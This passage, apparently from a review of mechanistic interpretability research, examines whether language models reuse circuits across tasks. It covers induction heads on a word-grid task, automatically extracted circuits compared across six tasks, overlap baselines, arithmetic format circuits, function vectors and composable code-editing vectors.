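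*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) reports a similar mixture of reuse and sensitivity in Pythia-410M, a model about the size of GPT-2 Medium. The researchers gave the model long strings of the letters B and C, in which the proportion of each letter shifts the model's preference between two answer words, and looked for the heads responsible. They then ablated eight heads, chosen using only such strings, on a task where the model had to pick which of two claims more reports supported, such as that an item is open or that it is closed. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they ablated random heads from the same layers.

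But the heads chosen for one ordering of the letters did not always work for another. The group scored how well patching a set of heads reproduced the effect of changing the proportions, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no improvement. Scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89 when a set was tested on an ordering it wasn't chosen for. These experiments show that the heads matter in both tasks, but ablation alone can't show that they do the same job in each.

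### Induction and the word grid

Instead of comparing two tasks, researchers can check whether a known part could explain a finding that seems to need a new mechanism. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a 4-by-4 grid. They took a random walk between neighbouring squares and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting list of words. To predict the next word well, the model has to put its probability on the current word's neighbours on the grid, though the prompt never mentions a grid.

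After enough words, the model does this, and the grid also appears in its activations. The group averaged the activations for each word and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation (the first two principal components). The words lay roughly where they do on the grid. To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly, so Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid and that this allows it to perform the task.

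Arditi (2026) proposes a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Any two consecutive words in the walk are neighbours on the grid, so a model that repeats whatever followed the current word last time will always give a valid answer, without any map.

To test this, Arditi ranked the model's 1,024 heads by how they behave on repeated random tokens, so the parts were identified before the task was considered. Ablating the top 32 induction heads reduced the model's accuracy on the walk from about 90% to about 40%. Ablating the top 32 previous-token heads reduced it to about 30%, while ablating 32 other heads reduced it only to about 85%. The grid still appeared in the plot after the induction heads were ablated, but not after the previous-token heads were.

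Previous-token heads could produce the grid as a side effect, because in a random walk the word they record at each position is always a neighbour of the current one. Averaged over many visits, each word's activation would then contain a little of all its neighbours. Arditi imitated this with random vectors $e_i$:

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. The original vectors are nearly perpendicular. After this single step, the cosine similarity is about 0.4 between neighbouring words in the middle of the grid, about 0.1 between diagonal ones, and still about 0 between words three or more steps apart. Plotting the new vectors gives a clear grid.

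Some evidence still supports the original claim. Park and colleagues had considered whether the model merely copies neighbours from the context, and calculated how quickly accuracy would rise if one earlier occurrence of a word were enough. With 25 words, it would pass 85% within 50 steps. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then faster. This counts against perfect recall after one or two occurrences, but it doesn't rule out induction heads whose influence grows as the evidence accumulates.

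They also moved a word's activation along the two plotted directions to where another word's activation lay. On the grid task, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a replication by jackransome on a personal blog, found that removing three directions that carry the grid reduced accuracy from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had no effect. The geometry evidently affects the model's predictions. But the same directions may also help to identify the current word, which induction needs to find earlier occurrences, so both interventions could be working through induction.

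Known parts probably account for most of the model's accuracy here, and this is one of the few such tests in a model with billions of parameters. Arditi goes further in a conference abstract, claiming that induction circuits can fully explain the performance. The ablations show only that these heads are needed. Testing whether they are enough would require keeping the induction circuits and ablating the other heads.

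Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so they also don't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words. Arditi acknowledges this gap. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a possible reason. In its theory, the activations for each word settle into a tight cluster only as the context grows.

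## Circuits extracted automatically and compared across many tasks

Tracing a circuit by hand takes so long that researchers have mostly compared two or three tasks, often ones they already suspected were alike. Automatic methods score every component in a model at once, which makes it practical to compare unrelated tasks too. If the circuits for adding numbers and for answering science questions overlap as much as those for two similar tasks, overlap is poor evidence that two tasks share an algorithm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) makes this comparison for six tasks in five models.

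### Estimating many patches at once

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Qwen3-4B, the largest model in the study, has 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks and about 350,000 neurons, so patching each of them on 1,000 prompts is impractical. Attribution patching instead estimates each effect by multiplying the gradient (how fast the output changes as an activation changes) by the amount patching would change that activation.

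The estimate can fail badly when the output has levelled off. Suppose an activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on an altered one, and the output rises with the activation up to 1 but not beyond. Patching would lower the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts:

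$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $a_c$ is the activation of component $c$, $x$ and $x'$ are the original and altered prompts, $z$ and $z'$ are their token embeddings, and $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer. With $m = 5$, the example has points at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the other two, so its average is 0.6 and the estimate is −2 × 0.6 = −1.2, close to the true effect of −1.

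Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same kind of product but propagates the gradient back through the network differently. It follows rules designed to conserve total attribution from one layer to the next, and it treats normalisation scales and attention patterns as constants, so it gives a component no credit for changing where a later head attends. This omission is serious for tasks like choosing between two names, where the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small work mainly by changing where the name-mover heads attend.

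Neither method describes what a component does, so someone still has to work out its role before comparing it with a catalogue.

### Four measurements

The six tasks are adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, the name task, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour (CopyColors), and two sets of multiple-choice science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). The models are Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B. For each task, Li and Subramani extracted a separate circuit from each of 1,000 prompts, keeping the top 10% of components in most analyses. They defined the task circuit as the components that appear in at least half of these circuits. They also repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons instead of heads and whole blocks.

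Suppose, for example, that a task has four prompts whose circuits are ABCD, ABCE, ABDF and ABCG, where each letter stands for a component. The task circuit is ABCD, because each of those components appears in at least two of the four circuits.

- Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. Here the shares are 4/4, 3/4, 3/4 and 3/4, so reuse is 81%.
- Necessity compares ablating the task circuit with ablating an equal number of random components of the same types. If accuracy is normally 80% and falls to 20% without the circuit and to 60% without the random set, necessity is (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5.
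- The specificity gap compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from other tasks' circuits. If ablating its own circuit costs a task 60 points of accuracy and ablating the others costs it 55 on average, the gap is 5 points.
- Jaccard overlap is the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number in either. ABCD and ABCH share three out of five, so their overlap is 0.6.

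### Stable components, specific neurons

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The same attention heads and MLP blocks recur in circuits from prompt to prompt, but ablating a task's own circuit harms performance on that task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit. Neurons recur less, but the difference in harm is much larger. These results used zero ablation, which can damage a model simply by putting its activations in a state that never normally occurs. Li and Subramani therefore repeated the ablations with average activations and found the same contrast. The difference in harm between ablating a task's own circuit and another task's was 1.6 and 6.9 points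 for heads and MLP blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

High reuse doesn't by itself show that a model has a mechanism for a task, because the same components can recur before the model has learned to do the task. In OLMo-2-1B, a model with published training checkpoints, reuse was highest during the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion training tokens, when accuracy on addition and on the multiple-choice tasks was near chance.

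Circuit size also partly explains the low reuse among neurons. A single prompt's circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 24,000 neurons, while the whole ARC Challenge circuit has about 170, so reuse on that task could not exceed 1%. Those 170 are still far from random, since a neuron picked by chance on a tenth of the prompts would practically never appear in half of them. They also matter a great deal for accuracy. In this model, ablating a multiple-choice task's own neuron circuit reduced its accuracy by 55–72%, compared with 26–31% for ablating other tasks' circuits. Circuit size can't explain this gap for ARC Challenge, because the other tasks' circuits are larger, averaging about 2,600 neurons. It could explain some of the gap for CopyColors, whose circuit has nearly 6,900.

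Addition is one of two tasks that depart from the general pattern, and the only one with clearly specific heads and blocks. When the researchers ablated only the components that addition did not share with the comparison task, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. Addition is also the only one of the six tasks whose answer is not in the prompt. The others mostly involve choosing among names, labels or truth values already in the prompt, so they may have more in common than their subjects suggest.

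The other exception is the name task, which kept its full accuracy when the researchers ablated its neuron circuit. An experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Ablating the 256 features that recur across name prompts had no effect on accuracy, but ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the natural log of the right name's probability by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt. An attention head can copy whichever name is correct, but a feature for Mary is only useful when Mary is the answer. A circuit built only from recurring units can therefore leave out the ones that produce the answer.

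Across the six tasks, features behaved much like neurons. The mean specificity gap was 28.3% of a task's normal accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, mostly because of addition. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits. This result covers only one model and one set of autoencoders, and how far such features belong to the model is a separate question.

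### How much overlap the circuit sizes force

Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. Its task circuits, extracted with EAP-IG, contain 22 to 25 components, of which 19 to 24 are MLP blocks. Some of the overlap between circuits is therefore a consequence of their size, since any two sets of 22 blocks from the same 26 must share at least 22 + 22 − 26 = 18.

The circuit sizes in Li and Subramani's appendix allow a rough estimate of how much. The table gives averages over pairs of tasks, for circuits found with EAP-IG. The first chance level is for circuits drawn at random from all components. The second also keeps the number of heads and MLP blocks in each circuit fixed.

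| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Components in the model | 234 | 700 |
| Of these, MLP blocks | 26 | 28 |
| Components in a task circuit | 23 | 58 |
| Of these, MLP blocks | 22 | 20 |
| Shared by chance, any components | 2 | 5 |
| Shared by chance, types kept fixed | 18 | 16 |
| Actually shared | 20 | 30 |

In Gemma, the 20 shared components are far above a chance level of 2 but only slightly above a chance level of 18. Once we know that EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks highly in this model, we learn very little more from the overlap between tasks.

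In Llama, by contrast, MLP blocks can account for at most about 18 of the 30 shared components, so an average pair of tasks must share at least 12 heads, compared with about two by chance. The multiple-choice tasks could explain much of this overlap. But some heads do matter for dissimilar tasks, since addition, which resembles none of the others, shares at least seven heads with the average other task, again compared with about two by chance.

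The near-zero specificity gap has a similar weakness. Llama's EAP-IG circuits contain 16 to 28 of its 28 MLP blocks, and a model that has lost most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at any task. If this explains the small gap, smaller circuits should be more specific, and some results suggest they are. The addition circuit became specific in most models when it was limited to the top 1% of components. The gap for neurons shrank from 29.4 to 18.1 points when the circuits grew from the top 10% to the top 30%.

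Necessity is hard to interpret for the same circuits. The random control is supposed to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit but none of the same ones. Gemma's addition circuit contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which leaves only two for the control, and Llama's circuit leaves none. The measured necessity may therefore include the general damage from losing MLP blocks.

The choice of method can matter more than the choice of task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlap by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlap by 0.56. The second average is high partly because of the Gemma models, where the overlap between tasks is about 0.8, compared with roughly 0.35 to 0.45 in the other three models. Still, the two methods can produce very different circuits. For the name task in Gemma 2 2B, MLP blocks make up 95% of the EAP-IG circuit but 19% of the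 RelP circuit. A researcher who used only one method could therefore attribute the task mainly to MLP blocks or mainly to heads, depending on the method.

### Shared infrastructure or useful reuse

Li and Subramani offer two possible explanations for the overlap. One is that MLP blocks are infrastructure that all later computation needs, for instance because they store knowledge or convert tokens into a more useful form. The other is that training has produced reusable operations that serve many tasks and help the model generalise.

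Seventeen components belong to all six task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen are MLP blocks, which the paper does not analyse further, and three are attention heads. One head sends 76% of its attention from the last position to the marker at the start of the text. Such heads, known as attention sinks, seem to contribute little information about the prompt. Another sends 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, much of it to the digits in addition, the truth values in logical expressions and the names in the name task. The third divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, where it favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

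The second head is a possible primitive, since fetching the tokens a task is about would be useful in almost any task. So far the only evidence is where it attends on 16 prompts per task. We would also need to know what information it moves and whether later components use that information in the same way across tasks.

The neuron results are evidence against treating the overlap in MLP blocks as reuse of an operation. The tasks mostly share blocks, but their neuron circuits barely overlap. The Jaccard index is at most 0.19 in any model, except between the two ARC tasks, where it is 0.35 to 0.56. Two tasks can therefore depend on the same block while relying on different neurons inside it. Like the processor transistors that all three Atari games needed, a shared block may be indispensable without explaining any one task. A block is also much too large to be a primitive, with 9,216 neurons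 in Gemma 2 2B.

This doesn't undermine the 78% overlap between the name and colour circuits, which was measured on heads only. The researchers also checked what the mover heads did in both tasks, which can't be determined from an automatic score.

### Comparing connections instead of components

Circuits for different tasks seem to overlap much less when they consist of connections. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, used EAP-IG to score the connections between heads and MLP blocks on ten tasks, including making verbs agree with their subjects, naming a country's capital, and the name and colour tasks. For each task in each of five models, they took the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of performance. The median overlap between tasks was 0.11.

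The overlap should be compared with the largest value possible and the value expected by chance. The circuit for verb agreement contains 0.71% of a model's connections on average and the colour circuit 3.00%, so their overlap would be about 0.24 even if the first lay entirely inside the second. Two random circuits that each hold 2% of the connections would overlap by about 0.01. Hanna and colleagues found that nearly all the overlaps were significantly higher than expected for uniformly random circuits. They did not use a baseline that keeps component types fixed, which would give a higher expected overlap if the circuits favour connections to the same MLP blocks.

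If models connect the same general parts differently for each task, circuits for different tasks should share many components but few connections. The two studies' combined results fit this pattern, but the studies used different models and tasks, and Hanna and colleagues chose a different circuit size for each task. A direct test would compare both kinds of overlap in the same circuits.

They also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks' prompts. Circuits for grammar and word knowledge performed better on one another's tasks than on tasks involving reasoning, facts or keeping track of a situation. These circuits did not share especially many connections, so their success on one another's tasks may depend mostly on a few important ones, which would not be apparent from a count that treats all connections equally.

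Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used similar methods to separate a task's content from its appearance. One task was to calculate "2 * 1 + 3", and another was to write the same expression in words. The circuits for these two tasks were not notably similar, while the circuits for calculating from numerals and from number words were relatively similar. This suggests that the circuit depends more on what the model has to do than on the symbols it reads. However, the researchers scored only the first token of each answer. In the writing task that token is "two", so the model only had to name the first number.

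In their third arithmetic task, the models had to say which part of an expression to calculate first. Neither the circuit for this task nor the calculation circuit could fully perform the other's task. We might have expected the calculation circuit to contain the other one, since people treat this choice as a step in working out the answer. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models skip this step and calculate in some other way, perhaps with a collection of heuristics. If so, researchers who based a catalogue of parts on how people divide up arithmetic would look for a part that the models don't use.

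### When overlap predicts success

Overlap between circuits is more informative if it predicts behaviour. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They scored MLP neurons at the last position of the prompt and kept the top 1% for each format. To score neurons in formats that a model usually got wrong, they traced the answer the model actually gave.

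| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with the numeral circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means the two circuits share roughly a quarter of their neurons. Two random sets of the same size would overlap by about 0.005. Models with more overlap did better in English (r = 0.75) and Spanish (r = 0.58), though the correlation in Italian was not significant.

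A stronger model might have both more overlap and higher accuracy, so the results for individual problems are more convincing. Nearly every model used its numeral circuit more on the English-word problems it solved than on those it failed. The group then patched the numeral circuit's activations and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between two answers. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, the shift was larger on problems the model solved. The relationship was much weaker for random neurons.

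This is the best evidence here for useful reuse, because the model tends to succeed when it draws on neurons it already uses for the same operation. It doesn't show that the model uses a shared algorithm, as de Varda and colleagues acknowledge, because they don't know what the neurons compute. The model also got many problems wrong even when it drew on the numeral circuit, so something else must cause those errors.

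*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares circuits for arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. The overlap between circuits peaks at a small set of top-ranked neurons and then falls as lower-ranked neurons are added, so the lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one format. If the ranking were uninformative, the overlap would keep rising as the circuits grew. A single overlap figure can therefore combine neurons shared across formats with neurons that serve only one.

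However, circuits for the same task do not always share components. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) examines models that accept both text and images, and compares their circuits for the text and image versions of each task. At the positions that hold the text or the image, the two circuits overlap barely more than random circuits of the same size would.

Heads do not always overlap heavily between tasks. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses another method to rank heads and neurons for six kinds of instruction, and finds that only a negligible fraction are important for all or most of them. One of its models is Llama-3.2-3B, in which EAP-IG circuits for different tasks share at least a dozen heads on average. The paper proposes that models process the different kinds of instruction through a common sequence of stages, but use different components for each kind.

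## Function vectors: compact representations of which task to perform

Given "hot → cold, up → down, big →", a language model will usually continue with "small", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. By the final arrow, the model's activations must encode that the task is to give opposites rather than French translations. If a model represents the task in a compact form, researchers can extract that representation, add it to the model's activations on another prompt, and test whether it combines with representations of other tasks.

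### Building a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for this information in the outputs of attention heads, because heads move information from the worked examples to the end of the prompt. Their method has four steps.

1. Run the model on many prompts that give worked examples of a task $t$ and end with a new word. For each head $a$, average its output at the last token to get $\bar{a}^{\,t}$.
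2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt $\tilde{p}$ no longer shows a rule. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises:

$$\text{effect}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

3. Average this effect over many prompts and tasks, and keep the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the largest averages. The group kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B.
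4. Add up the average outputs of those heads for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

The result is the function vector for task $t$. The group tested it by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, French translation, past tenses and plurals.

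| Model | No examples | No examples, plus vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These tests used only questions that the model answers correctly after ten worked examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. On 34 further tasks, adding the vectors to prompts without examples gave 46.1% accuracy in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. Choosing which attention heads to use made a large difference. In GPT-J, adding the average of the whole residual stream instead gave only 9.5% accuracy without examples.

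The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues 'The word "improvement", means' with "to make better", but with the antonym vector it writes "deterioration". Across many words substituted for "improvement", the vector raised the share of antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%.

No head conveys the task by itself, since even the strongest one in GPT-J raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.05 on average. The top ten heads attend mainly to the answers in the worked examples, as induction heads would. But only three score fairly high on the repeated-token test for induction heads, so a catalogue that listed only induction heads would leave out most of this group.

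### Adding a vector or replacing a state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently found something similar in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They gave a model worked examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and stored the residual stream at the last arrow in a middle layer. Then they ran the model on a real query without examples, such as "Corn →", and replaced the arrow's state at the same layer with the stored one, which couldn't contain the answer for corn because it came from the plum prompt. They called the stored state a task vector.

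Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept around 80–90% of the models' accuracy with the examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the vector, accuracy was 10–20%. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes a common variant, which averages the state at the arrow over many prompts for the same task.

Adding a function vector leaves the rest of the residual stream in place, whereas inserting a task vector discards everything the model has computed at that position so far, so the only remaining information about the examples is in the inserted state. The task-vector experiment is therefore better evidence that one state can hold enough information to select the task, though Todd and colleagues' function-vector method does identify which heads supply that information.

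Hendel and colleagues also gave LLaMA examples of one task while inserting the vector for another. The model mostly performed the vector's task, even though it could still attend to the examples. When the examples were of picking the last item of a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. When the examples were of past tenses and the vector was for "-ing" forms, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

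### An instruction, not an answer

When Todd and colleagues added the country-capital vector to a sentence about a visit to Mongolia, GPT-J wrote about Ulaanbaatar. When they added the same vector to a sentence about Belarus, it wrote about Minsk. The choice of city must therefore depend on what the model has stored about each country. For this reason, Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as triggering a procedure rather than performing the task itself.

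"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" uses antonyms to show that a function vector does more than shift every word by a fixed amount, the way adding an offset to a country's vector might give its capital. If adding an offset $d$ to "hot" gives "cold", and adding $d$ to "cold" gives "hot", then $2d = 0$ and the offset does nothing. The later layers must therefore carry out some nonlinear computation. This fits the finding that a function vector has much less effect when researchers add it in a late layer, where few layers remain to do that computation.

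A function vector could also work by making a whole class of answers more likely, such as all capital cities. To test this, the group converted each function vector into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, then built a new vector that matched the 100 most likely words. For capitals, the new vector reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original. For antonyms, it reached 4.8%, compared with 48.2%. Making a set of words more likely therefore seems to explain much of the capital vector's effect but very little of the antonym vector's.

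*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) covers 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its vectors are the difference between average activations with and without worked examples, and they worked best when added in layers 2–8. Nadaf also applied each model's final output step to earlier layers, and the right answer became readable only in layers 28–32. The models could therefore be doing a long computation between the instruction and the answer.

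The vectors worked better on tasks that the model was already better at without examples (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87). Nadaf concludes that they redirect existing abilities rather than teach new ones. The correlation only suggests this, because a hard task would probably score low on both measures whatever the vectors do. The reported accuracies also overstate typical performance, since they come from the best layer and the best of at least eight strengths. Even so, accuracy was only 3–39% on reversing a word, compared with 82–98% on forming the past tense.

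### Arithmetic on list tasks

If a vector can stand for a task, it might have parts that stand for steps of the task. Todd and colleagues tested this on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". First-copy should give "Italy", first-capital "Rome", last-copy "France" and last-capital "Paris". They built function vectors for the first three tasks from examples and combined them to obtain one for last-capital:

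$$v^*_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

This should work if each vector is the sum of a part $s$ that says which item to select and a part $t$ that says what to do with it:

$$(s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{copy}}) + (s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{capital}}) - (s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{copy}}) = s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{capital}}$$

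The researchers made eight such combinations. For each one, the table compares the accuracy of the combined vector, a vector extracted directly from examples of the same task, and the model given ten examples. Unlike the earlier figures, these include questions that the model gets wrong even with examples.

| Operation on the last item | GPT-J: examples | GPT-J: direct vector | GPT-J: combined vector | Llama 2 70B: examples | Llama 2 70B: direct vector | Llama 2 70B: combined vector |
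|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% | 67% | 60% | 68% |
| Company behind a product | 35% | 30% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 34% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
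| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

Combined vectors worked well in both models for capital cities and the two kinds of capitalisation, and in GPT-J some of them beat prompting with ten worked examples. Past tenses worked only in the larger model, Llama 2 70B, and French worked in neither. In Llama 2 70B, the vector extracted directly from French examples did just as badly as the combined one, so the vector arithmetic is not what fails there. The combined vector was at least as accurate as the direct one on all eight tasks in that model.

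Model size alone does not explain the differences. In Llama 2 13B, the combined vector for capitals reached only 37%, compared with 73% for the direct vector. The combined vector scored higher in GPT-J, which has less than half as many parameters.

Todd and colleagues suggest that the combinations may work because selecting a word and transforming it are different components of these tasks, and the vectors could trigger a separate mechanism for each. If so, a catalogue could describe last-capital with two general entries instead of one entry for the whole task. But accuracy alone can't show that there are two mechanisms, because adding the vectors could work even if the later layers used separate neurons for each combination.

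These tasks are also a favourable case, because the order of the two steps doesn't matter. Taking the last country and finding its capital gives the same result as finding all the capitals and taking the last. In many other combinations, the order does matter. Reversing "abc" and then dropping the last letter gives "cb", but dropping the last letter first gives "ba". A plain sum of two vectors is the same in either order, so a model would need some other way to represent which step comes first.

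The effect of combining vectors can also depend on the prompt's format. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) studied a different kind of "task vector", the change in a model's weights after training on a task. They added two of these changes together and measured how far the combined effect differed from the sum of the separate effects. On one set of coding prompts the difference was 6.9 percentage points, but it fell to 0.3 when they put the same prompts in the instruction format used during training. Researchers have yet to show whether combined function vectors are similarly sensitive to format, and a test that uses only one format could miss this.

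### Steering a program and its language separately

Writing code is a more demanding test, because the model has to produce a whole working program rather than a single word. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) asked whether models represent what a program computes separately from the programming language.

Each prompt describes a task, such as summing the digits of a number in Java, and ends with formatting instructions that are the same for every task. After the model has read the prompt, the researchers stop it from attending to the task description. It must then rely on what it has already stored at the positions of the formatting instructions. Of the 26 models, those that were best at programming could still often write a correct program under this restriction.

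The group then edited the stored state. To change the function from $f$ to $f^*$, they averaged the difference between the two functions over a set $\Lambda$ of programming languages:

$$\Delta_F = \frac{1}{|\Lambda|}\sum_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\big(\bar{Z}(f^*, \lambda) - \bar{Z}(f, \lambda)\big)$$

Here $\bar{Z}(f, \lambda)$ is the average stored state for prompts that ask for function $f$ in language $\lambda$. If the state is roughly the sum of a function part and a language part, as in the list arithmetic, the language parts cancel in the subtraction. For example, adding the difference between the states for multiplying and summing digits, measured in languages such as Rust and Haskell, should turn a request for a digit sum in Java into one for a digit product in Java.

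In three of the best models, and in a recurrent model, edits measured only in other programming languages usually had the intended effect. The researchers could also start from a prompt that named neither a function nor a language, add one edit for the function and one for the language, and get a program that passed six tests in the intended language. They had not used that combination of function and language to measure either edit. The same edits did not work in Pythia-6.9B, an older model without extensive training on code.

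This is stronger evidence that an instruction has separable parts than the list tasks provide, because the model must use both parts throughout a program. But the four functions all process the digits of a whole number, and the researchers chose them because the models could write them without rereading the description. The edited state is also much larger than a function vector, because it consists of the keys and values at many layers and positions.

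### Why a model might separate them

Christensen and colleagues suggest that models learn this separation because the same functions recur in many languages. Suppose a model needs 10 dimensions to represent a function's progress and 5 for each of 20 languages. A separate copy of the function for every language would take 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 dimensions, while one shared copy can make the same predictions with 10 + 20 × 5 = 110.

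They tested this in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. One of three "functions" determined the pattern of symbols in each sequence, and one of eight "languages" determined which tokens stood for those symbols. When each layer could attend only to the latest eight positions, the combined edits worked in 99% of trials. A transformer without that limit predicted the sequences about equally well, but the edits worked in only 9% of trials.

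The unrestricted network may still have reusable parts elsewhere. It had little need to store the task at the shared ending, because it could access the description at any time. After the researchers hid the description, the network succeeded on only 8% of trials, even when its own prompt had named the right task. The failure therefore shows that the edit was in the wrong place, but not whether the network separates function from language.

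The same problem arises in large models. In Mistral-Small-3.2, edits at the shared ending mostly failed. With the description visible, they weren't enough to override it, and with the description hidden, the model became much worse at programming. A researcher who tried only this method could conclude that Mistral has no reusable representation of the task, when it may have one elsewhere.

### Where the parts stop separating

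Even in the successful models, the parts of the instruction are not fully independent. The group added a third edit for strategy, meaning whether a program uses a loop or calls itself. Combining all three edits was much harder than combining two. Strategy edits could also carry over features of the programming language they came from. In one case, an edit for looping taken from Haskell made Gemma-4-31B write valid Java in a Haskell-like style, with a chain of operations on a stream of digits.

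Edits were also less reliable when they had to change a program at a particular step. The researchers estimated edits that modify a computation, for example by squaring its result or by squaring each digit beforehand. For the digits 2 and 3, squaring the sum gives 25, while summing the squares gives 13, so the answer depends on when the squaring happens. On new functions, languages and wordings, these edits produced the right program in 48 to 111 of 160 cases, depending on the model.

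In 48 of the recurrent model's 49 failures, its program contained the change the edit called for, such as squaring something, but still computed the wrong thing. This is what we would expect if adding a vector can convey that a step is needed but often fails to convey where it belongs.

Averaging can also remove what makes a task unusual, leaving a vector that selects a more familiar task. One invented function adds 1 to each digit before summing them. When the group showed Gemma-4-31B a single program for this function and transplanted the resulting state, the model wrote a correct program in 42 of 50 cases. When they averaged the states from programs in several languages, it wrote an ordinary digit sum in all ten target languages. The averaged state worked in 28 of 30 cases in the other three models, so this isn't a general limit.

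### Tasks that one vector may not capture

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like one worked example, formed by blending all the examples in the prompt. They derive this for simplified transformers that have only linear attention layers. Up to scaling, such a network predicts the output for a new input $x$ from a single blended example $(x_{tv}, y_{tv})$ as

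$$\hat{y} = y_{tv}\,(x_{tv}^{\top} x)$$

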